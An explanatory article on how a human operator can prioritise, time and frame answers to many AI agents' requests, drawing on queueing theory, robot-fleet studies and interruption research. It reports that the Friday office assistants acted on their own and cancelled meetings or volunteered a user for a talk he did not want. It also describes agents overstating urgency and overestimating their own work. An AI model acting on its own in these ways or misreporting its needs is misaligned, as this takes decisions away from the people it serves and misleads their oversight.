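- no request has to wait for the answer to another
- the operator finishes each request before starting the next
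- the operator knows each service time, and it doesn't depend on the order

In practice, requests keep arriving. The rule is still optimal for random arrivals if each request's delay does harm at a constant rate, service times follow an exponential distribution, and the operator switches to any higher-priority request as soon as it arrives. The model assumes that switching takes no time. But a person who drops a half-read code change has to reread much of it later, so finishing it first is often better.

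Uncertain service times are less of a problem. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, the report of a 1987–1990 research project, found that dividing by the expected service time gives a nearly optimal order, even when several machines share the work. A team of operators could share one list, with each person taking the top request when free.

Service times often depend on the order, because the operator can answer a second question about a project faster if they have just read about it. Lenstra and Shmoys exclude this case because it makes scheduling as hard as planning the shortest tour through a set of cities. A designer can still handle the obvious cases. Suppose a request with a delay cost of $1 a minute takes 10 minutes on its own but only 4 minutes right after X. Its priority rises from 0.10 to 0.25 as soon as the operator finishes X, so it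 should come before Z.

Some questions also depend on others. An agent might need to know which customer list to use, at a delay cost of $0.10 a minute, before it can ask about a mailing that loses $6 a minute. If each question takes five minutes, the one about the list has a priority of only 0.02. But the two together have a delay cost of $6.10 over ten minutes, a priority of 0.61, so the operator should answer both before Y. Finding the best order is computationally hard when the dependencies can form any pattern. *A Simpler Primal-Dual Proof of Lawler's Algorithm*, by Paes Leme and Shmoys, states that fast exact methods exist for some common patterns, such as combinations of chains and parallel branches.

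### Deadlines and rising delay costs

A deadline makes the delay cost jump. If a report is due at noon, waiting until 11:59 may do no harm, but every minute after noon does a lot. In 1995 Jan Van Mieghem proposed a generalised cμ rule for delay costs that rise with time. It ranks each request by its current delay cost multiplied by its service rate. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* that this rule gives a request with a deadline no priority until the deadline has passed.

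Their alternative looks ahead:

priority = service rate × expected delay cost after a further random wait

average further wait = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The arrival rate counts only requests of the same type. If the operator can settle 12 requests an hour and six with deadlines arrive each hour, the rule's average look-ahead is 10 minutes. If nine arrive, it is 20 minutes.

Suppose delaying one request costs nothing before its deadline and $10 a minute afterwards, while delaying another costs $1 a minute throughout. Both take equally long to answer. Under Van Mieghem's rule, the request with the deadline moves ahead only once it is late. Under the look-ahead rule, it moves ahead 23 minutes before the deadline if six requests arrive an hour, and 46 minutes before if nine do. A busier operator has to start earlier because more requests are likely to cause delays.

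In simulations, the look-ahead rule had lower delay costs than every other rule Li and colleagues tried. They don't prove it optimal, and the older rule is close to optimal when the operator is almost fully busy. Their method also requires delay costs that never fall. A question about a meeting no longer has a delay cost once the meeting ends, so the system should then remove it from the queue.

Sometimes the operator can't meet every deadline. Suppose one request takes 30 minutes and is due in 30, while two others take five minutes each and are due in 32 and 34. Answering them in order of deadline makes both short ones late. If missing any of the three deadlines would be equally bad, the operator should answer the long one last, so that only it is late.

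A low-priority request may wait a very long time. Suppose an operator receives 11 requests an hour, each taking five minutes on average, and always answers the ten high-priority requests before the one low-priority request. By a standard queueing formula, high-priority requests wait an average of 28 minutes before the operator starts on them, and low-priority requests wait an average of five and a half hours. If the operator answered requests in order of arrival, the average wait would be 55 minutes. If high-priority requests alone filled the operator's time, a low-priority request might never get an answer.

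If the delay penalty rises with a request's age, old requests eventually reach the front. This is right if the harm really grows, for example because a supplier's offer is about to expire. If the designer raises the penalty only to clear the queue, the operator spends time on requests that don't merit it. It may be better to set a time limit, after which the agent takes a safe default action and withdraws the request. Among requests of the same type, Li and colleagues prove that the oldest should come first if delay penalties never fall.

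### Robots that may get stuck while they wait

Smith's rule covers requests where the only effect of waiting is that losses grow. But an agent left waiting may also get stuck, get into more trouble or finish on its own. Choosing which agent to help while all of them keep changing is a restless bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler has to choose which machine to play, and the machines are "restless" because they keep changing even when nobody plays them.

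*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to delivery robots in a city. Each robot drives through a series of waypoints. At every step it may reach the next waypoint, stay where it is or get stuck, for example in a pothole. A stuck robot stays stuck until an operator helps. An operator can also take over a robot that is still moving, which changes its chances of success.

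In principle, a computer could work out the best choice for every combination of robots' situations. With seven waypoints, however, each robot has 15 possible states, so ten robots have more than 500 billion combinations. A method that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988 avoids this by looking at one robot at a time:

1. Imagine that the robot has its own operator, who charges a fee for every step of help.
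2. Work out when the robot should pay for help. It should usually accept if the fee is low and refuse if it is high.
3. Find the fee at which helping and not helping are equally good. This is the Whittle index of the robot's current state.
4. Send the available operators to the robots with the highest indices, as long as these are positive.

For a stuck robot at its last waypoint, the index has a simple formula. In the simulations, each step costs 4 for a stuck robot and 2 for a moving one, and help adds 0.75. Costs count 1% less for each step further into the future, so a robot that stays stuck forever costs 400 in total. If the operator can drive the robot straight to its goal, this gives:

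index = 99 × cost of a stuck step × chance that one step of help succeeds − 0.75

The index is 276 if the chance of success is 70%, and 237 if it is 60%. Apart from the constants, this is the cμ rule, with the chance of success as the service rate. The index can also rank robots that are still moving. If a moving robot has a 30% chance of reaching the goal and a 30% chance of getting stuck at each step, and the operator would have a 70% chance of getting it there, its index is 3.8. The operator should free the stuck robots first, then help this one instead of waiting for it to get stuck.

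The method works only if the problem is indexable, meaning that raising the fee never turns a state where the robot should refuse help into one where it should accept. Otherwise, a robot might refuse help at a fee of 3 and accept it at 5, so no single fee would describe how much it needs help. Dahiya and colleagues give a test that a designer can apply to each state of each robot separately. Robots always pass when the operator can drive them on to the next waypoint. When the operator can only free them in place, they pass if they don't get stuck too often and help is likely enough to work. In one example, a 15% chance of success per step is enough.

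Of 1,000 random problems, between 940 and 999 were indexable, depending on how much weight the future had in the model. The test is stricter than necessary, so it confirmed only 452 to 700 of them.

In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index came close to the best possible policy, although it got somewhat worse as the number of robots per operator grew. With up to 25 robots, Dahiya and colleagues compared it with simpler rules, which finished in this order:

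1. the Whittle index
2. helping the robots that gain most from help now, as if later help were free
3. looking one or two steps ahead and assuming no help afterwards
4. helping stuck robots only, chosen at random if there are too many

The index is also fast. With nine robots and three operators, choosing with it took about two millionths of a second, while looking two steps ahead took a minute.

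All of this was simulated, with known probabilities and identical operators who switched between robots instantly. An organisation could estimate the probabilities for software agents from its logs, but the logs will contain few similar cases when an agent has a new kind of task. An important difference from the robots is that most agents waiting for an answer may find it without the operator.

### Fleet-DAgger and the return on human effort

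Robots can also learn from the help they receive, so a minute of an operator's time may reduce the number of later requests. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this with 100 simulated robots that shared what they learned. Ten simulated humans, which were programs already trained for the tasks, took turns helping them. Their measure of success was:

return on human effort = (humans ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + human time spent helping)

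In the experiments, the new method sent humans first to stuck robots, then to robots that were unsure what to do, and then to robots at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, it left stuck robots alone so that the humans could spend their time teaching. The reward was the number of completed tasks, and the method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the other methods.

The advantage was less clear by other measures. After training, Hoque and colleagues ran each fleet without further teaching. In a task that involved controlling a humanoid body, the fleet trained with the new method succeeded 771 times, and the fleet whose helpers had gone to random robots succeeded 746 times, a difference within the variation between runs. In a task with a robotic hand, random help did better, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. In a test with four real robot arms and two people,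 the new method did only slightly better. Hoque and colleagues suggest that when several moves are equally good, a robot can be unsure which one a person would choose even if it doesn't need help.

A fleet that does very little can also score well on the ratio of completed tasks to human time. If one fleet completes 1,000 tasks with 100 units of human time, and another of the same size completes 30 tasks with one unit, the second scores three times as high. An organisation that uses this measure should also look at the number of completed tasks.

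The experiments also tested how long a human should stay with one robot. A minimum of five steps worked better than one, because leaving too soon wasted the visit. It also worked better than 20 or more, which kept other robots waiting. With only one human for 100 robots, robots got stuck faster than the human could free them. More humans helped, but 50 did little better than 25.

*IIFL (2023)* continued this work without assuming that all human helpers act the same way. Fleet-DAgger is now mainly useful as an early attempt to compare ways to allocate human help. Its simulated helpers never got tired and needed no time to understand a robot's situation.

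### When a third agent changes the order

Smith's rule, the look-ahead rule and the Whittle index all give each request a score that doesn't depend on the other requests in the queue. Scoring requests this way can fail when agents can find answers themselves. Wang and colleagues show how, using the same model of searching and asking that produced the thresholds for a single agent. The operator can answer one question in each period while the other agents can search. An agent needs only one search to find out whether the records contain its answer.

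| Agent | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

A search costs 0.01, while asking and answering a question cost 0.10 together. If only A and B are waiting, the expected costs are:

- answer A first: 5.11 for the first period, plus a 90% chance that B still needs an answer, which costs 1.10, for a total of 6.100
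- answer B first: 5.11 for the first period, plus a 25% chance that A still needs an answer, which costs 4.10, for a total of 6.135

The operator should answer A first, but only just. When C joins them, the totals change.

| Waiting agents | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

B should now come before A, although neither has changed. C can get its answer only from the operator. If the operator answers A first, B's search will probably fail, so C has a 90% chance of waiting an extra period while the operator answers B. If the operator answers B first, A will probably find its own answer, and C's chance of waiting the extra period drops to 25%. At 0.5 per period, answering B first saves 0.325 on C's wait, which is more than the 0.035 that answering A first would save.

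No score based only on A and B can put A higher in the pair and B higher in the group of three. Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated random groups of three agents and kept 3,942 in which one of the first two agents clearly deserved an answer before the other. Adding the third agent reversed their order in 80 cases (2.0%). In 32 of these (0.8% of the total), it also changed which agent the operator should answer first.

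### Pricing the delay between each pair of agents

Calculating the best order for the whole group is practical only when there are few agents, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how much each pair of agents delay each other:

price of sharing = cost when two agents share an operator − cost if each had its own

If neither agent can find its answer or do other work, this price is the average wait for the operator multiplied by the lower of their delay costs. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the operator is available half of the time, the average wait is 2 and the price is 1 × 2 = 2.

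Their pairwise policy estimates the cost of a group by adding up what each agent would cost with its own operator and the extra cost of sharing an operator for each pair of agents. Before each period, it compares the possible plans for who asks, who searches and whom the operator answers, and chooses the one with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost.

The separate losses for A, B and C are 4.10, 1.10 and 0.60. Pairing adds 0.90 for A and B, 0.50 for A and C, and 0.50 for B and C. The sum is 7.70, slightly more than the true minimum of 7.36. The policy still chooses correctly because at most two agents will be waiting after the next answer, and its estimates for pairs are exact.

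Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal when at most two agents lack an answer. When more agents lack one and only the operator can provide the answers, the total it is meant to minimize is at most twice the lowest possible. In 180 test cases of this kind, the policy was optimal in 175 and within 6% of the minimum in the other five. There is no such general guarantee when searches can still succeed. The designer can calculate a limit for a particular group, but this takes about as long as finding the best solution.

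The pairwise policy was compared with several alternatives in 864 simulated cases with three or four agents. One alternative let each agent decide as if it had the operator to itself. The last column shows how much the pairwise policy saved over each alternative.

| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case | Saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
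| Each agent decides separately | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, highest delay cost first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from weighing, for each agent, whether to search or ask the operator. Coordinating the agents adds only about 1%, because agents in small groups seldom interfere with each other. Agents that decide separately tend to search too little, because they don't account for how a successful search also frees the operator to help the others.

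Wang and colleagues simulated groups of up to 48 agents, running each simulation 200 times. Compared with separate decisions, the pairwise policy saved more in larger groups, with savings of 2.3% for four agents and 12.1% for 48. The largest saving in a single setting was 19.9%. With 48 agents, the operator also had to answer about five fewer questions. Each choice took 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

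The policy needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the operator is available. Wrong estimates raised its cost by less than 1% on average, but by up to 10% in individual cases. When the estimate of the operator's availability was 20 percentage points too low, separate decisions worked slightly better than the policy.

### A test with AI agents and a scripted human

Wang and colleagues also had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol do a version of their purchasing example. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier without being told the longest acceptable delivery time. A search gave it six documents, which included the correct limit only if the search succeeded. Any documents without the correct limit were decoys, such as old versions, drafts and suppliers' suggestions. A program played the human and always gave the right answer.

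Four agents shared this scripted human in each run, and the experiment covered ten groups of tasks in each of four settings. The table compares the pairwise policy with separate decisions.

| Human available | Cost of a search | Average saving | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 2.0% | 7.2 points |
| Always | 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 2.5% | 14.7 points |
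| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 11.2% | 27.2 points |

The 11.2% saving comes from the setting in which the human's attention was scarce and searching was expensive. When the agents decided separately, all four asked the human and never searched. Under the pairwise policy, each group averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions to the human.

The results vary so much because the cost of each run depended mainly on when the human happened to be available. With ten groups, the standard error of the 11.2% saving is nearly nine points, so the runs alone don't rule out that the policies are equally good in this setting. The mathematical model, which predicts an average saving of 9.4%, provides stronger evidence. The agents made no mistakes in their extractions, calculations, searches or final choices, so the model describes these runs exactly.

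The test shows that agents can recognise the right document among these decoys, but it provides little evidence about people. The scripted human was available at random, answered at most one question in each period and never misread one. A real operator is more likely to check in for ten minutes, answer several questions and leave, so it would help to have questions ready when they arrive. Wang and colleagues mention this as future work. Every answer in their test also took the same time, so nobody has yet tested the pairwise policy on a queue that mixes two-minute questions with half-hour code reviews.

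### When a simple score is good enough

For most operators with a handful of agents, sorting requests by delay cost per minute of service time is probably good enough. Wang and colleagues confirm that answering in order of delay cost is optimal when only the operator can answer the questions, the agents have no other work, and all answers take equally long. When answers take different amounts of time, as they do for X, Y and Z, the designer has to divide each request's delay cost by its service time.

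If agents can search, the designer can multiply the loss from another period of waiting by the chance that the agent will still need the operator. In the example with A and B, this gives 1.03 for A and 0.99 for B, which correctly puts A slightly ahead. This rule still gets the order wrong when C joins, but the resulting loss is only 4%.

A pairwise policy is worth considering when dozens of agents share an operator who is often away and searches take a lot of computation. Some researchers have instead let robots bid for help, which also takes the other robots' needs into account. Both methods need comparable estimates from all agents. If one agent overstates the harm from delay by a factor of ten, the operator will answer it too early under any of these rules.

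## Choosing when and how to interrupt

Even when the right request is at the top of the queue, the operator may be in the middle of something else. An interruption then takes more time than the answer itself, because the operator loses track of the current task and has to pick it up again. How disruptive this is depends largely on what the operator is doing, so a request can justify an alert at 10:00 but not at 10:05.

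### What an alert is worth

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) worked out when a program should tell a busy person about a new email. Their method also works for an agent's request:

1. Estimate what the person is doing. The program gives a probability to each activity, such as focused writing, browsing or a meeting. Its evidence includes the calendar, the software in use, typing and the sound in the room.
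2. Multiply the cost of interrupting each activity by its probability, and add up the results. This is the expected cost of alerting.
3. Estimate the message's delay cost per minute in the same way, from the probability that it is urgent.
4. Estimate how long it will be until the person looks at their messages unprompted.
5. Compare the delay that an alert would save with the expected cost of alerting.

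net value of an alert now = (delay cost per minute × minutes until the person would look anyway) − expected cost of alerting

Suppose an agent's question has a one in four chance of holding up a release, which would cost $2 a minute, and can otherwise wait at no cost. The expected cost of delay is $0.50 a minute, so if the operator would look in 20 minutes anyway, an immediate alert saves an expected $10. Suppose also that interrupting focused work costs $18 and interrupting light work costs $3.

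| Chance that the operator is doing focused work | Expected cost of alerting | Net value of an alert now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6 | $4 |
| 80% | $15 | −$5 |

The program should interrupt in the first case and wait in the second. Interrupting and waiting are equally good when the chance of focused work is about 47%.

This formula leaves out the value of review because the operator will see the question with or without an alert. But if the agent will take its default action in ten minutes, before the operator next looks, the alert also preserves the full value of review.

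Even when an alert has a positive net value, it may be better to send it a little later. Suppose interrupting costs $6 now but will cost only $3 in five minutes, when the operator finishes a test. An alert then still saves 15 minutes of delay, worth $7.50, so its net value is $4.50, compared with $4 for an alert now. Horvitz and colleagues suggest counting only the delay until the person is next free. By that count, an immediate alert saves five minutes, or $2.50, which is less than the extra $3 it costs to interrupt now.

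Several requests can share one interruption:

net value of a joint alert = sum of the delay costs saved − cost of one alert about all the requests

If telling the operator about each question now would save $4, and an alert costs $9 for the first question plus $1 for each additional one, then an alert has a net value of −$5 with one question, −$2 with two and $1 with three. Adding up the savings can overstate the total when questions are related. For example, if two agents are holding up the same release, the sum may count the same delay twice.

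### How Microsoft tested PRIORITIES

Horvitz and colleagues built an email program called PRIORITIES to apply these ideas. They trained it on about 1,500 messages of high or low priority, then tested it on 250 high-priority and 250 low-priority messages that a user had picked from a large inbox. It separated the two groups well. One of the three researchers also rated the urgency of 200 emails from 1 to 100, and the program's estimates correlated at 0.9 with those ratings.

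That is impressive for 1999, although the person who gave the ratings had also helped build the program. Both tests measured how well PRIORITIES ranked messages. The paper reports no trial of the alerting rule, so it provides no evidence that the alerts came at good moments.

Some of the program's clues would also work badly for agents. PRIORITIES looked for phrases such as "right away" and "as soon as possible", so it would probably have sent the Anthropic engineer who complained about juice boxes an alert for each one.

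Microsoft staff started using PRIORITIES in 1998. A later paper, *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2002), describes a simpler way to control alerts, in which users set how urgent a message must be to interrupt them while they are typing, talking or in a meeting. The program could hold an alert until a meeting ended. It also used records of each person's absences to forecast when they would return, and a few weeks of data were enough for useful forecasts. A designer could use the same method to estimate when an operator will next look at the queue.

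The interruption cost is harder to estimate. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites an experiment in which interrupted people took up to 27% longer over their task and made up to twice as many errors, and studies in which people needed 10 to 25 minutes to recover and resume. If all that time were lost, one interruption would cost $10 to $25 at a wage of $1 a minute, or $100 to $250 when the price of attention is $10 a minute. These figures are probably too high for most interruptions, because people may do other useful work before they return to the task. An organisation can get a better estimate by holding back some harmless requests at random and comparing how long the operator's own tasks take with and without the interruption.

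### Four ways to deliver a request

A program can announce a request without forcing the operator to deal with it immediately. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four methods:

- **immediate:** the new task takes over the screen as soon as it arrives
- **negotiated:** a brief signal announces the task, and the person chooses when to do it
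- **mediated:** a program holds the task until the person seems less busy
- **scheduled:** tasks appear only at fixed times

Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. They practised for about an hour and then tried every method of interruption. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and included 80 small matching tasks, which covered the game while it kept running. The mediated version usually waited until few people were in the air before showing the matching tasks, and the scheduled version switched to them every 25 seconds.

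| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Saving people in the game | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Doing the matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Completing the matching tasks | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Avoiding mistakes in the matching tasks | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Pleasing the participants | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

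McFarlane concludes that negotiation, where people choose when to handle an interruption, is the best method overall unless small delays are critical. People who negotiated did best in the game, but they left more matching tasks late or unfinished. An operator who can always postpone agents' requests may also answer them late or never.

Choosing when to start may not explain the whole advantage of the negotiated version, because people could also return to the game with matching tasks still waiting. In the other versions, they had to clear the queue first. People couldn't pause the game, so playing it resembles supervising moving vehicles more than reading a document. Seventeen people liked negotiation best, but five ranked it last, so operators should be able to change the setting.

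Checking the queue on a schedule may be enough when delays cost little. If an operator checks every hour, a request waits 30 minutes on average. When an interruption costs $6, waiting is cheaper than an immediate alert if delay costs less than $0.20 a minute. A designer could leave those requests for the hourly check, use a small signal for more urgent ones, and interrupt the operator when a live checkout is charging the wrong price.

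The operator also has to trust that a real emergency will get through. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Anderson, Hübener and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which people who turned off their phone notifications felt more productive but worried about being less responsive than others expected. An operator with the same worry may keep checking the queue, which interrupts their work just as an alert would. Too many alerts cause a different problem. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017), a survey, reports that people mostly dismiss irrelevant notifications and may uninstall the applications that send them.

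### Waiting for a natural break

If a request can wait a few minutes, the program can hold it until the operator finishes a step. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether this helps. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and another began. Adamczyk and Bailey then used the points most people agreed on to predict good moments to interrupt.

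Sixteen people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web. During some tasks, a news story filled the screen and they had to choose a headline for it. The story appeared at a moment predicted to be good for interrupting, such as just after a correction, at one predicted to be bad, such as halfway through a correction, or at random.

| Rating | Increase from good to random moments | Increase from good to bad moments |
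|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 43% | 56% |
| Frustration | 20% | 49% |
| Time pressure | 37% | 55% |

Good and bad moments differed statistically significantly on all three ratings, but good and random moments did so only on time pressure. The study therefore gives better evidence for avoiding bad moments than for searching for good ones. Part of the effect may come from the video task, where interruptions at bad moments covered the clip people were trying to watch.

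Timing had no significant effect on how long people took to finish the task or return to it. Adamczyk and Bailey point out that their log recorded times only to the nearest second, so it could have missed small differences. Even if a well-timed alert saves no time, being less annoying may matter to someone who gets fifty requests a day.

In these experiments, a person watched the participant's screen and triggered the interruptions by hand. Iqbal and Bailey built Oasis to find the breaks automatically from what the user does on the computer. It looks for three sizes of break:

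- **small:** a programmer stops editing code and starts to test it
- **medium:** the programmer moves to another file in the same project
- **large:** the programmer leaves the project and opens a music player

Iqbal and Bailey's earlier experiments found that interruptions did less harm at larger breaks, but a large break may not come for a long time. An application can therefore set which size of break Oasis waits for. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), they report that their software detected breaks reasonably well but had trouble telling the sizes apart. People found notifications at breaks less frustrating than immediate ones and reacted to them faster. The best size of break depended on how relevant the notification was to the person's work.

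The easiest break to detect comes just after an operator answers an agent's request, because the software records the answer. Another short question then may not disrupt them much, particularly if it concerns the same project. But an operator who gets a new request after every answer may never return to their own work, so the system should limit how many it sends in a row. It should also help them return, for example by reopening the file they were reading at the line where they stopped. Anderson and colleagues recommend such reminders after an interruption, and a short warning beforehand so that people can finish their thought.

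All these studies used older desktop tasks and mostly brief interruptions. An agent's request may take half an hour to settle, so the operator needs a good moment to start and, before opening the request, a rough idea of how long it will take.

### When nobody answers

An operator may miss an alert, or see it but have no time to answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes serious problems of this kind with office assistants that the researchers built for their own group. Each assistant, called Friday, could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user to give a talk and order lunch.

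The first version learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room waiting for news. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. This led to four memorable failures:

- One Friday generalised too far from earlier choices and cancelled a meeting with the division director.
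- Another got no answer in time and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The time limit stopped Friday from waiting endlessly, but it led to bad decisions. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave Friday plans with several steps. It could ask the user, take the decision back, postpone the meeting to allow more time, ask again and finally decide itself. They write H(5)A for a plan that gives the human five minutes to decide, then lets the agent decide. Each plan's score is the expected quality of the decision minus the harm from waiting and from any postponement, taking into account how likely the user is to answer by each moment.

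For a small meeting in which the user plays an active part, their model gave these scores:

| Where the user is | Friday decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

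The losses are enormous because the model makes the penalty for waiting rise steeply. Asking first and then deciding beats both simpler plans in all three places. Postponing helps slightly when the user is in the office, but not when they are away and less likely to answer.

A designer can use a simpler test to choose the time limit. The agent should keep waiting as long as:

chance of an answer in the next minute × loss the answer would avoid > delay cost per minute

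Suppose the operator has a 10% chance of answering in any given minute, and an answer would avoid an expected loss of $40. Each minute of waiting is then worth $4. If delay costs $1 a minute until a release is due at 3:00 and $6 a minute afterwards, the agent should wait until 3:00 and then take its default action.

The agent might also pay to postpone the release. Suppose a postponement costs $20 and allows 15 more minutes for an answer, with each minute of waiting costing $1. The chance of getting an answer in that time is 79%. The postponement avoids an expected loss of about $32 and adds about $8 in expected waiting costs, so the agent gains about $24, or $4 after the fee. A five-minute postponement at the same price would gain only about $12, which is less than the fee. One long postponement is therefore better than several short ones.

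Ten people used the Fridays heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the change, Scerri and colleagues report, no Friday repeated any of the four failures. The users included the system's builders, who probably knew its weaknesses better than most. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

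Such plans can be simple. For choosing a speaker, where the costs hardly changed from week to week, the researchers replaced their planning software with three lines of code for "ask, then decide" and got nearly the same results. But in simulations with random costs and up to 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan passed control more than once in 70% of cases.

Letting the agent decide at the end is reasonable for most meetings. But the fixed rules for irreversible actions still apply, so a plan for a payment or a deletion should end with the agent holding the money or keeping the data. Before that, the agent could try a second person or ask a supplier to extend an offer. Scerri and colleagues also let users forbid particular actions, so a user could stop Friday from cancelling meetings on its own. If the agent acts before the operator answers, it should withdraw the question and leave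 a note of what it did and how to undo it.

### What a request should contain

An operator who opens a request should be able to tell quickly what the agent needs and what will happen if they do nothing. The checkout agent's question about discounts could look like this:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | May customers combine a coupon with the loyalty discount? |
| Default action | Refuse combined discounts |
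| Deadline | Friday at 17:00, when the checkout opens |
| Result of a wrong choice | About $300 in lost sales, and one setting to change |
| Evidence | The current terms don't cover this. Two orders last year combined both discounts. |
| Time needed | About two minutes |

The default action and the deadline let the operator postpone the question safely, or skip it if the default is acceptable. Knowing what would happen after a wrong choice helps them decide how carefully to read. The evidence saves them from searching the files again, but it should include facts that count against the default. If the agent left out the two old orders, the operator might approve the refusal without realising that the shop had once allowed both discounts.

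This list follows from the earlier calculations, not from an experiment on request forms. The fields also depend on the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. A deadline from the release calendar is easier to trust than one the agent made up, so the request should link to the deadline's source.

### Whether to recommend an answer

When the agent asks for a decision, it can also recommend one. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested the difference in chess, where computer advice is extremely accurate. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, about 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with master titles. They played some full games with no help, some with an "action signal" that showed the best move at certain critical moments, and some with an "attention signal" that marked those moments without showing a move.

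Both signals helped the players. Action signals helped more with the immediate move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals improved the later moves as well as the immediate one.

Attention signals gave expert players just over 70% of the benefit of action signals, and they helped novices less. INSEAD Knowledge recommends action signals when time is short or the person is too tired to think a problem through, provided the advice is reliable.

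Coding agents often overestimate their own work, unlike a chess program, whose best move is almost certainly good. An operator who follows an agent's recommendation without checking won't catch any mistakes. Recommendations are therefore safest for routine choices where the agent has a good record and a mistake is easy to undo. For a risky decision, the agent could show the evidence first and reveal its recommendation only after the operator has chosen. This takes the operator longer, so it makes sense only for the few requests where an independent judgement is worth the extra time.

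A recommendation also has to suit the person who will continue from it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) examined this in chess too. A move is rated strongest on the assumption that the player will continue perfectly, which most people can't do. The researchers used models of human play to find the moves that would work best given how the player was likely to continue. When they could advise a player only a few times, these moves led to better results than the strongest ones, especially for players of low and middling skill.

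The real players in the study had to follow the advice, whereas an operator can ignore it or follow only part of it. The idea still applies to an agent that recommends a new database design. The fastest design may be a poor recommendation if nobody on the operator's team understands it and the team would have to maintain it without help.

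## Keeping requests comparable when agents compete

If a designer judges each agent only by its own task, an agent gains by overstating how urgent its requests are, and the other agents wait longer.

Suppose four requests are waiting, each takes the operator 10 minutes, and delaying them costs $6, $2, $1 and $1 a minute. If the operator answers them in that order, the total delay cost is $170. Now the agent with the last request claims that its delay costs $10 a minute and moves to the front. Its delay now costs $10 instead of $40, but the other three requests each wait 10 minutes longer, which adds $90, so the total rises to $230. If every agent claims $10 a minute, the operator can only pick at random, and the total averages $250.

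### What a free label can convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The more their interests differ, the fewer ranges there can be.

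Suppose urgency runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each agent wants the operator to treat its request as 10 points more urgent than it is. Exact numbers won't work, because the operator would learn to subtract 10 and the agents would learn to add 20. But two labels can work, with "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for the rest. The operator treats "low" as 15 and "high" as 65, the averages of the two ranges. An agent whose request has a true urgency of 30 wants it treated as 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so agents with less urgent requests do better with "low" and agents with more urgent ones do better with "high".

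A third label would not stay informative. Five labels would work only if agents wanted less than 2.5 extra points, and if they wanted 25 or more, even two labels would give the operator no information. The problem is worse still if an agent always gains by going first, however trivial its request.

The model has a single sender and assumes that both sides reason perfectly, so it doesn't predict how many labels a real queue can support. It does show that adding levels to an urgency scale doesn't add information if the agents' aims conflict. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which senders can withhold facts but can't falsify them. A designer can bring requests closer to those models by asking for facts that software can check, or can penalize false claims.

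### Exaggeration and ignorance

An agent may also call a minor request urgent because it cannot see what else is waiting, which may be why the Anthropic engineer's agents all sounded equally urgent. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of three or four tasks, agents with correct estimates that ignored each other needed 2.67 answers from the operator on average, compared with 2.55 under the best possible policy. Not accounting for other requests did fairly little harm by itself there, and a program that sees the whole queue can correct for it. Showing the queue to an agent that exaggerates would only reveal how much urgency it has to claim to get ahead.

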